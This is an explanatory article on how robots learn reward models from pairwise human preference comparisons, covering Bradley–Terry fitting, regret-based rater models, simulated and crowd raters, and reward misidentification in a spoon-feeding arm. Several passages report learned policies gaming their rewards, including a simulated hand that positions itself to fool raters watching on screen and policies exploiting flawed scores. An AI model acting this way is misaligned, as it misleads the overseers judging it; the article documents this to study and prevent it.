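# Reliability of reward learning from human preference comparisons in physical control

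## How a robot learns from pairwise comparisons

In reward learning from preference comparisons, a person watches two short recordings of a robot attempting a task and picks the one they prefer. A program fits a scoring function to these choices, which can number from a handful to several thousand, and a learning algorithm then trains the robot's controller to earn high scores. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. It is best known from chatbots, whose developers use much the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

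The recordings are called clips, and each is a short stretch of the robot's states and actions, often one or two seconds long. A preference comparison is one rater's judgement of which of two clips is better. The scoring function is the reward model, usually a neural network, which gives every moment of behaviour a number. The controller is the policy, which maps what the robot senses to what it does. The true reward is the score that expresses what people want. Nobody knows it for a real robot, but experimenters know it in a simulation because they wrote it.

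### Why ask for comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs somebody to write the reward as a formula, which can be hard. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of setting a table, where the formula would have to capture where the cutlery goes, how carefully the robot treats fragile plates, whether it points a knife at somebody nearby, and how fast it works. The formula also has to be computable from the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula is risky because the policy will maximise it as written. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions learning programs that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

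Showing the robot what to do avoids the need for a reward formula but has other problems. A person cannot easily act out the motion of a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape. A policy that copies demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often demonstrate something other than what they want the machine to do.

The roboticist Erdem Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that people often find it easier to choose between two motions than to guide a robot arm through a task by hand. His group has used comparisons together with ratings to fit the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton to its wearer. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration contains a whole sequence of commands, so a robot learning from comparisons may need many more rounds of feedback.

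### The loop

The version that most later work follows comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who tried it on simulated robots and video games. They ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total score from the current reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of clips out of the resulting recordings and sends them to a person.
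3. Another program refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Comparisons gathered this way, on the policy's latest behaviour, are called online. Offline comparisons are all collected before policy training starts. Offline collection suits a real robot because the robot doesn't have to run a partly trained policy while a person watches, but it means no rater can reject new behaviour that appears during training.

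In *PAWS* (2026), a study of one such learning method, ten people each judged 50 pairs of clips for each of two simulated arm tasks, button pressing and door opening. They saw the two videos side by side, could play, pause and stop them, and had to choose one because the interface offered no tie option. Christiano and colleagues also let raters call a pair equal or skip it as impossible to compare.

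Real robot arms have learned from far fewer human comparisons when given other training data too. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an arm learned to lift a banana from 5 human comparisons and to open a drawer from 10. It also had 50 demonstrations per task, half of them successful, and two or three thousand more pairs of clips that the software labelled automatically. The test was ten episodes per task. A policy that fails one time in ten would complete ten episodes without failing about 35% of the time, so results like these are better evidence that the method needs few human comparisons than that it is reliable.

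### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, researchers need an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Add up the reward model's scores over each clip and call the totals R(A) and R(B). The chance that the rater prefers clip A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The right-hand form is a logistic curve. The predicted probability that a rater chooses clip A is 0.5 when the two clips have equal totals, and it rises towards 1 as A's total increases relative to B's. If A totals 3 and B totals 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

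Fitting means adjusting the network until its probabilities agree with the recorded choices. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −Σ [ y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and one half for a tie. In the example, a rater who picks A adds −log 0.88, or 0.13, to the loss. A rater who picks B adds −log 0.12, or 2.13, and the fitting procedure then narrows the gap between the totals. Raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of A from 0.88 to about 0.84 and limits how much a single careless click can change the reward model.

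The rater judges a whole clip, but the reward model has to assign a reward to each moment in it, and it can assign these rewards wrongly. When Torne and colleagues fitted a reward model to preferences between full table-setting runs, its score jumped near the end of a run, although the robot had completed no major step at that point.

### What the choices leave open

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' totals. If both totals rise by 100, to 103 and 101, the difference is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to average zero.

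Adding the same amount to the reward at every step is harmless in a task of fixed duration, since every possible run's total changes equally, but it matters when a run can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the learner loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step changes no comparison, but each step now earns a point, so the best plan is never to reach the goal. The opposite shift is worse for a machine whose run ends when it crashes, because if every moment scores below zero, crashing soon loses the fewest points. Many experimenters avoid the problem by making all runs the same length.

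The assumption that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards is doubtful. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall when the clip ends. In the other, it swerves out of an imminent crash but scrapes the bricks. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before any penalty, but most people would presumably choose the second. Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, and in a simple delivery game this predicted human choices better than summed reward did. The problem matters for heavy or fast machines because a one-second clip can end just before the harm occurs.

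### What a physical body adds

This mathematics is not specific to robots. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and explains why this is harder than checking mathematics or code. Software has to infer success from imperfect sensors, and each trial takes time on a real machine. One wrong action can ruin the task or break the hardware before the outcome is scored. Quality also comes in degrees, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't capture.

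Peeling vegetables with a knife combines all of these difficulties. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an arm whose policy issues commands ten times a second while a lower-level controller corrects the contact 500 times a second. They used one expert's ratings instead of pairwise choices, because no formula captured what makes a good peel. The policy trained on cucumbers succeeded in every cucumber test but in only five of ten zucchini trials, although the two vegetables look much alike. The researchers suspect that the zucchini's firmer skin and softer flesh changed the forces on the blade, which is the kind of change a rater watching a video would miss.

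Human raters can also misjudge what they see. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people taught a simulated hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which people could not distinguish from actual reaching on the screen.

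Raters comparing two runs of a physical task must also weigh different qualities, such as speed and safety, in a single verdict. Torne and colleagues encountered this problem with a robot serving toast. One run used the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another used the spatula properly but dropped the toast. The researchers let raters name the qualities they cared about and compare the runs on each one separately. On four real-world tasks, the resulting policies beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method. The team also avoided the usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which learns from fresh trials after every update. It works well in simulation but needs too many trials on a real arm. Those trials take time and can break objects or injure people, whereas a chatbot's bad draft can be discarded.

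### Coverage, distribution shift and synthetic labels

Because trials are expensive, raters compare clips of only a small fraction of what the robot might do. Coverage describes how well those clips represent the situations that the trained policy will reach. Adding more clips of the same situations doesn't improve coverage, just as a longer test drive on flat, dry streets doesn't show how a car handles hills or rain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that some gaps remain even with unlimited comparisons, between clips of any length, from a rater whose errors follow the logistic curve exactly. Those comparisons place no constraint on the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment. For example, if a simulated floor is never slippery, the comparisons don't determine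 what score the network gives a slip.

Distribution shift is the difference between the behaviour used to fit the reward model and the behaviour the model later has to score. Policy training itself causes this shift, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well and can end up behaving in ways unlike anything in the fitting data. Wan and colleagues point out that this drives the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly.

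Synthetic labels are comparisons answered by a program that knows the true reward, instead of by a person. They are fast, free and perfectly consistent, but available only where the true reward is already known. The program that Christiano and colleagues used always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Such a program does not get tired, and camera angles cannot mislead it. Some researchers build deliberate mistakes into their simulated raters to make the test harder, and *PAWS* replaced synthetic labels with answers from its ten people on two tasks. Success with synthetic labels shows that the learning algorithm can work when the answers are good, but it gives little evidence about whether people's answers are good enough.

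### Four meanings of "reliable"

A reward model can be reliable in one sense but not in another. The easiest sense to check is how well it predicts raters' choices. Researchers fit the model on some of the comparisons, then measure its held-out accuracy, which is how often it picks the same clip as the rater in the rest. This measure is appealing largely because it needs no further robot time, but the result applies only to the kind of recording used to measure it. Wan and colleagues cite a system whose accuracy differed by eight points between real video and video of the same tasks generated by a learned simulator.

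A laboratory with several finished policies instead wants to rank them correctly. It uses the reward model to score many runs of each policy and ranks the policies by their average scores. Random errors tend to cancel in the averages, but errors that favour the way one policy moves do not. For example, a model that overrates smooth motion will rank the smoothest policy first even if that policy fails at the task.

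Producing a good policy is a much harder test of a reward model, because training searches for high scores whether or not they are correct. A reward model might judge 98 clips in 100 correctly and, in the other two, mistake a gripper hovering above a cup for a grasp. The flaw barely lowers held-out accuracy, but a policy trained on the model may learn to hover. Such a failure is called reward misidentification: the model predicts unseen comparisons well, but the policy trained on it does badly by the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the danger to engineers fitting the reward model to compare behaviour and then using it to train a policy. Wan and colleagues go further, saying that good average accuracy is enough for ranking but that a training reward must have no exploitable region at all. Robotics has no shared benchmark for testing for such regions.

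A policy that scores well on the true reward may still break a safety limit, because gains in one part of the reward can offset losses in another. For example, a run that earns 10 points for speed and loses 4 for striking a table beats a careful run worth 5. A limit on force or distance allows no such offset, so evaluators have to check it separately from the score. Wan and colleagues report that the benchmarks that do so agree that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

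## Simulated robots trained on a few hundred comparisons

Earlier experiments with human comparisons used devices with about four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method on bodies with dozens. They used eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a program that computes how jointed bodies move and collide: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a running half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant", an arm reaching for a dot, and two carts balancing poles.

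Each task has a reward formula built from distances, positions and speeds. The team hid the formula from the learning program and used it only to produce synthetic labels and score the finished policies. They also stopped the simulator from ending a run when a robot fell, because a sudden ending is a hint about the task. Instead, a fall reduced the score, and the policy had to learn this from the comparisons.

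### Eight tasks and 700 comparisons

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged six of the tasks. One of the researchers judged the arm and the half-cheetah because time was short. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 decisions by the policy. Raters spent three to five seconds on each pair, so 700 comparisons took roughly 35 minutes to an hour.

For comparison, the team trained other policies on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and others directly on the true reward. With 700 labels, the learned rewards nearly matched the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the true reward. The team guesses that a learned reward also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a success, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier.

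Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on the ant task, where they were more useful. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, and this guided training better than the small bonus for staying upright in the original reward formula.

These figures are rough. Each synthetic result averages five runs, but each human result comes from a single run, so differences between them could be due to the rater or to chance. The hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

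The contractors also had an easier job than a real user would, because their instructions described the reward in words. For the hopper, they were told that the centre of the robot should move to the right, with height breaking ties. The experiment therefore tested whether people can pass on a goal that somebody has already defined, not whether comparisons can draw out a preference that nobody has written down.

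The team's best-known result is a simulated hopper that learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward formula. One or more of the researchers answered 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that a hand-written reward took two hours to devise and produced a less elegant flip. Because there was no true reward to score against, the evidence is a video, which is reasonable for a backflip but would not be for a task whose failures are rare or hard to see.

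The backflip also took about 70 hours of simulated practice, which on a physical machine would mean almost three days of continuous jumping and falling. The 900 pairs of clips add up to about 45 minutes of footage, so people judged roughly 1% of what the robot did while learning.

### Choosing the pairs and allowing for mistakes

With so few comparisons, it matters which ones the rater sees. Christiano and colleagues fitted an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each model on its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some repeat and about 37% are left out, and used its omitted comparisons to check it for overfitting. They then put the three models' scores on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward for training the robot.

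The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the rater. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the rater's choice, and sent the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If three models put the probability that the rater prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the rater's answer will correct at least one of them, but if all three put it at 0.9, the answer will probably provide little new information.

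But Christiano and colleagues call the method crude, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Later results are also mixed. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing by uncertainty beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot, while choosing pairs to be as different from one another as possible gave no improvement. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that its own active method did much worse than random choice on two of twelve tasks.

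Some programs compute new motions designed to be informative. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that the search for such motions can get stuck and produce a pair in which neither clip reveals much about what the person wants, which also makes it harder for the person to give a useful answer. To address this, they started from a demonstration and kept the best motion so far among the options, so that at least one was always sensible. Fifteen people each spent about 30 minutes using this method to teach a physical seven-jointed arm a reaching task, and they rated the result above that of a method that learned from demonstrations alone.

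Another problem with relying on disagreement is that three models fitted to overlapping data can share the same mistake. They then agree about the clips that would expose it, so the program does not prioritize showing those clips to people.

The other safeguard is the allowance for one random answer in ten, which changes the predicted probability to

P′(A over B) = 0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05

This adjustment turned 0.88 into 0.84 in the earlier example. It matters more when the gap between the totals is large. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives a vote for the worse clip almost no probability, and one such vote adds 10 to the loss. Under the adjusted formula no probability can fall below 0.05, so a single vote can add at most about 3.

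### When all the comparisons come early

The team then removed parts of the system one at a time, using 700 synthetic labels and five runs for each variant. The most revealing variant collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The full system collected only a quarter of them then, using clips of an untrained policy, and gathered the rest at a gradually falling rate as the policy improved.

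The early-only version did poorly, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to distribution shift. An untrained walker thrashes on the ground, and comparisons between such clips show which kinds of thrashing are better, but not how to score the fast upright stride that comes later. The reward model has captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises that part can behave bizarrely. Careless raters cannot explain the poor result, because every label in this test was correct.

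The clearest example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is from the video game Pong. A policy trained on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The paper concluded that, in general, human feedback has to continue during training, though later experiments have found that comparisons collected during training do not always help.

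Comparisons collected in advance can also lead to milder failures. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, 2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons from recorded data for two simulated walker tasks, running and flipping. The learned scores clustered towards the middle of the range, so good and bad moments looked more alike than they were. Policies based on those scores earned substantially less reward than policies based on the true reward.

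Two other variants help explain why the method uses clips and comparisons. Asking about single frames instead of clips worked much worse for the same number of questions. Fitting the reward model to a clip's exact total reward also worked much worse on the robot tasks than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies widely. Longer clips gave more information per question but less per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. This length uses raters' time efficiently but doesn't account for how long a robot's mistakes take to cause harm.

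### What raters cannot see

A reward model can learn only from what is visible in the clips people compare. In the standard example, a simulated hand hovered in front of an object and only seemed to grasp it. OpenAI solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

Everyone who watches through that camera makes the same mistake, unlike an accidental keypress, so extra raters, majority votes, and assuming that 10% of answers are random don't help. Policy training makes the problem worse, because a pose that fools the raters wins comparisons and the policy is then rewarded for producing it more often. The white lines worked because somebody had noticed the misleading pose and knew why it fooled the raters.

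The standard MuJoCo reward formulas subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces that motors apply at the joints. A person watching a clip cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties from the true reward. That was fair for their purposes, since no rater could have taught the policy about them, but it means that the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward that excluded torque penalties. On a real robot, torque determines how hot the motors get, how fast the gears wear, and how hard the arm pushes on whatever is in its way. An engineer who cares about these things has to measure them with sensors and limit them separately.

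### Whether people add up rewards

The contractors' instructions also include the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A rater who follows it judges a clip only by what happens in it, much as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. In the earlier example of the two cars near a brick wall, such a rater should choose the car that is about to crash.

Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge by how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best available ones. They call this shortfall regret. Where actions have predictable results, the formula is

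regret(clip) = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)]

R(clip) is the sum of the rewards in the clip. V is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from a given situation onward. A clip containing only best moves has zero regret, and any other clip has more. The same logistic curve as before, applied to regret(B) − regret(A), gives the chance of preferring A.

The main example is a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If the goal is six steps away, V(start) is −6. In clip A the robot takes two steps towards the goal. The clip's total is −2 and four steps remain, so V(end) is −4 and the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. In clip B it takes two steps away from the goal. The total is again −2, but eight steps now remain, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Because the totals are equal, a model based on summed reward predicts an even split, while one based on regret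 predicts that about 98% of answers will favour A.

The choice between the two models also affects what a robot can learn about risk. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that can take a safe action worth nothing or gamble on an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth half a point on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize drops to 9, the gamble loses half a point on average and the safe action is better. A perfectly consistent rater who goes by summed reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the robot can't learn which action to take from these comparisons, however many it gets.

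A rater who judges by regret evaluates the decision rather than its outcome, so they prefer the gamble only when it is worth taking, regardless of whether it wins or loses. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited regret-based comparisons, covering every possible pair of clips, always determine the best policies.

Inconsistent choices by a rater who compares summed rewards can help reward learning. If people err more often when two totals are close, the frequency of their errors indicates how far apart the totals are. Choices made by a program that always picks the higher total don't provide this information.

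To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a point or two for each move. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. They scored each model of these judgements by its average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing would score 0.69, while the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57.

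Regret clearly did better than summed reward, but the differences were small. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Both models left much of what people chose unexplained.

With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards fitted under the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The results also depended on which clips were compared. The researchers had gathered a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, and without it that model's policies did worse than moving at random.

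If people judge clips by regret but the program models their choices by summed reward, it will fit the wrong quantity with no visible error. The regret of a clip is also a sum over its steps, so the same fitting procedure works, but the number it assigns to each step is the step's negative regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is named after this error. With a perfect fit, the policy would still be right, because only the best moves score zero and all others score less. But the comparisons don't fix the zero point, so the fitted scores may be slightly too high. In a task that ends at the goal, the policy could then get a higher total score by delaying its arrival.

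The main objection to the regret model, raised in *SP3O* (2026), is that it assumes people know, or can estimate, how good each action is compared with the best alternative. *SP3O* proposes a compromise that requires less knowledge of how the world responds to actions. The objection is stronger for robots than for delivery vans, because most people can see that a van has turned the wrong way, but few can tell whether a six-legged machine has put its weight on the best leg. Regret also takes a lot of computation, since V depends on the best policy for a reward that the program is still learning. Knox and colleagues tested the regret model only on small grids.

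People's judgements also depend on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same delivery game and tried to push people towards one preference model or the other. Showing each clip's summed reward or regret on screen shifted people's choices towards that quantity. So did teaching them to calculate it, with ten people in each group. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some conditions but not in others.

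The training was less useful when people moved to a new game with different rewards. Only those who had learned to judge by summed reward, not those who had learned to judge by regret, kept doing so. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. A robotics team would need this kind of transfer, because it cannot teach raters the correct regret for a task whose reward it doesn't know. It can still decide what raters should take into account, say so in the instructions, and fit a model that matches those instructions.

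### Simulated mistakes and a real crowd

Most researchers cannot afford a fresh group of people for every experiment, so Lee and colleagues wrote programs that make human-like mistakes. All of them start from the true reward r and a version of the logistic formula with two adjustable numbers:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B)))], where S = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t)

H is the number of steps in the clip and t counts them. A large β makes the simulated rater consistent, and β = 0 makes every answer a coin flip. When γ is below 1, later moments count for more than earlier ones. The benchmark has six simulated raters:

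- Oracle always picks the clip with the higher total.
- Stoc uses β = 1, so it often errs when the totals are close.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- Skip refuses to answer when neither clip earns enough reward.
- Equal declares a tie when the totals are close.
- Myopic uses γ = 0.9, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

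Mistake gets 10% of answers wrong, twice the rate implied by Christiano and colleagues' assumption. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, and half of those will be right by chance, which leaves 5% wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods performed well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, which was the harder of the two walkers, a rater who skipped pairs or declared ties was more useful than one who always chose. This supports giving people "tie" and "can't tell" buttons, since forcing them to choose when they are unsure adds noise to the data.

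These mistakes can depend on how much reward the behavior on the screen earns, but not on how it looks, so none of the six raters would be fooled by a gripper in front of a camera. A method that performs well with the Mistake rater can average out scattered errors, but it may still fail when raters make the same error consistently.

The most careful check against real people comes from Apple. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. They collected comparisons in ten rounds, with 50 people judging each pair and 2,033 taking part overall, and used the majority vote as the label. To start both on equal terms, they had the people and the synthetic labeller judge the same 200 pairs in the first round. The two agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75%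 for walking and 58% for running. Some of the disagreement arose because the crowd often declared ties and the synthetic labeller never did.

The table gives the policies' scores as a fraction of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved at the same stage.

| Task | After one round: people | After one round: program | After the last round: people | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
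| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

At first, when the walker was flailing, people's comparisons trained it better than the program's did. Metcalf and colleagues think this was because people marked two clips as tied when they were about equally bad, while the program always chose one. By the end, the program's comparisons had produced better results on all three tasks, and far better results on standing. The researchers think people struggle to guide a policy further once both clips look roughly right.

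That is worrying for physical robots, whose motions must be dependable, not just roughly right, before they are deployed. But the scoring favours the program, because the formula that grades the policies also produced the program's labels. Some of the gap may arise because the raters' criteria for good standing differed from the formula's. The walking policy trained by the crowd ran, with both feet leaving the ground. Christiano and colleagues had told raters on that task to prioritise movement to the right, so the crowd may have been following instructions.

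Agreement among the raters was a poor guide to the quality of their answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, it rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just as the policies trained on the crowd's answers were falling behind. After one round, training only on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave a score of 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.87 for pairs chosen at random. This is probably because the pairs everyone agrees on are the obvious ones, from which the reward model can learn little about close calls. Discarding disputed comparisons to clean up the data may therefore remove useful information.

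### When raters want different things

Disagreement can also mean that people have different goals. In a fast-moving wheelchair, one passenger may feel efficient and another frightened, so they may give different answers without either making a mistake. *PrefMoE* (2026) gives an example in which one crowd rater prefers the first of two robot motions, another prefers the second, a third calls it a tie and a fourth gives no answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also had difficulty when it moved from synthetic to crowd-sourced labels. The paper suggests that the crowd's answers may have mixed several distinct preferences, which a model of one rater cannot represent.

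A single reward model fitted to such answers is a compromise. If 60% of people want speed and 40% want smoothness, the fitted reward favours speed, and the policy may serve the minority badly even though held-out accuracy is no lower than it would be with careless raters. *PrefMoE* addresses this by combining several specialised scoring networks in one reward model. Another option is to fit a separate model to each person, but few people will answer enough questions for that, and every new policy needs its own safety testing.

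Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a fixed number of groups and fit one reward model to each. They assign each user to the model that best predicts that user's answers, refit each model to its current members, and repeat. Users also have a small influence on the other groups' models, which keeps a small group's model from overfitting to its few members. The engineer sets the number of groups, which determines how many policies need validation. The researchers have in mind devices such as powered exoskeletons, which American regulators treat as medical equipment that needs software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

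The method was tested with 30 simulated users on four simulated robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad, which is simpler than comparing two clips. Some tests added labelling errors modelled on those used by Lee and colleagues, which changed 16% or 28% of the labels. With users divided into three or five groups, the method generally served them better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and for the least satisfied 30%.

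Satisfaction still varied widely among users. On the ant, mean satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 for the least satisfied 30%. The users were programs, each with fixed weights on three qualities such as stability and speed. Their preferences never changed, and they made no errors in judging the videos. Kim and colleagues leave real people and physical robots to future work.

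## An assistive robot whose reward passed its test and failed in use

Reward models can fail because raters are careless or have conflicting tastes, but they can also fail when every answer they learn from is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022), the first systematic study of reward misidentification, demonstrated this with simulated robot arms, including one that feeds a person with a spoon. The reward models picked the better run in more than 90% of unseen pairs, yet policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the true reward.

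### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a seven-jointed arm carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in the itch-scratching task, a similar arm rubs a tool against a spot on the person's arm. Each task has a formula for the true reward. The feeding formula covers the distance from spoon to mouth, the effort of moving, the food that ends up in the mouth or on the floor, and the force on the person.

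Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded 324 complete runs of it, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the runs ranged from skilled to uncontrolled. Comparing every run with every other gave 324 × 323 ÷ 2, or 52,326, synthetic labels. The reward model had less to learn from than 52,326 independent comparisons would have provided, because all the labels came from the same 324 runs. Another 60 runs supplied 1,770 comparisons for the held-out test.

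The reward model was a small neural network. The team trained some policies on its scores and others on the true reward, each for a million steps. The success rates below are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

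Held-out accuracy predicted success poorly. Accuracy for reaching and feeding differed by one percentage point, but the feeding policy succeeded six times as often. More comparisons helped with feeding, where success rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with the full set. Over the same range, success rose only from 0.040 to 0.100 at reaching and from zero to 0.013 at scratching.

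The test was probably too easy. Many pairs compared a run with few random actions to a run with many, and a network can rank most of those pairs correctly by distinguishing smooth motion from jerky, without learning how good feeding differs from a near miss.

### Ruling out a failure of policy training

A bad policy does not by itself prove that the reward model is wrong. The learning algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scores highest. To tell these explanations apart, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with both rewards:

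| Task | Learned reward: policy trained on it | Learned reward: policy trained on the true reward | True reward: policy trained on the learned reward | True reward: policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gives the bad policy a higher score than the good one. A better training algorithm would therefore look for behaviour that scores even higher than the bad policy, which excludes the good policy. If the problem had been too little training, the good policy would have had the higher learned score, and more training might have led to it.

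The simulated half-cheetah shows the other kind of failure. With the full set of comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33% of runs, against 86% for the true reward. But the good policy scored 816 under the learned reward and the bad one 191, so the reward model ranked them correctly and the training algorithm had failed to maximize the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the reward model's success to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input.

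On a real robot, nobody has a policy trained on the true reward, but a few runs that people agree are good can take its place. If the reward model scores the new policy above those runs, but people watching can see that it is worse, more policy training will not help.

The success rates are a poor guide to real robots because they come from a simulator and from runs made by corrupting an expert. A team building a new feeding robot would not have such an expert. It would also see different mistakes, and would presumably stop the arm before the spoon passed the person's ear. The experiment shows that this failure can occur even when the labels are flawless, but not how often to expect it on a real robot.

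### The spoon behind the head

Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, measured forwards from the mouth, so that x is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A sensible reward is minus the distance to the mouth, −|x|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. Another candidate is −x. If the spoon stays in front of the mouth throughout a clip, both rewards give that clip the same total. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts the same probabilities under either reward for comparisons between such clips. However many of these clips people compare, their answers cannot show which reward is right.

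The two candidates come apart once the spoon goes past the mouth, as in these five-step runs:

| Spoon positions (cm) | Total of minus distance | Total of minus signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0, 0, 0 (stops at the mouth) | −30 | −30 |
| 20, 10, 0, −10, −20 (carries on behind it) | −60 | 0 |

The run that stops at the mouth scores 30 points higher than the other run when the reward uses distance, but 30 points lower when it uses signed distance. With signed distance, the score keeps rising as the spoon moves further back.

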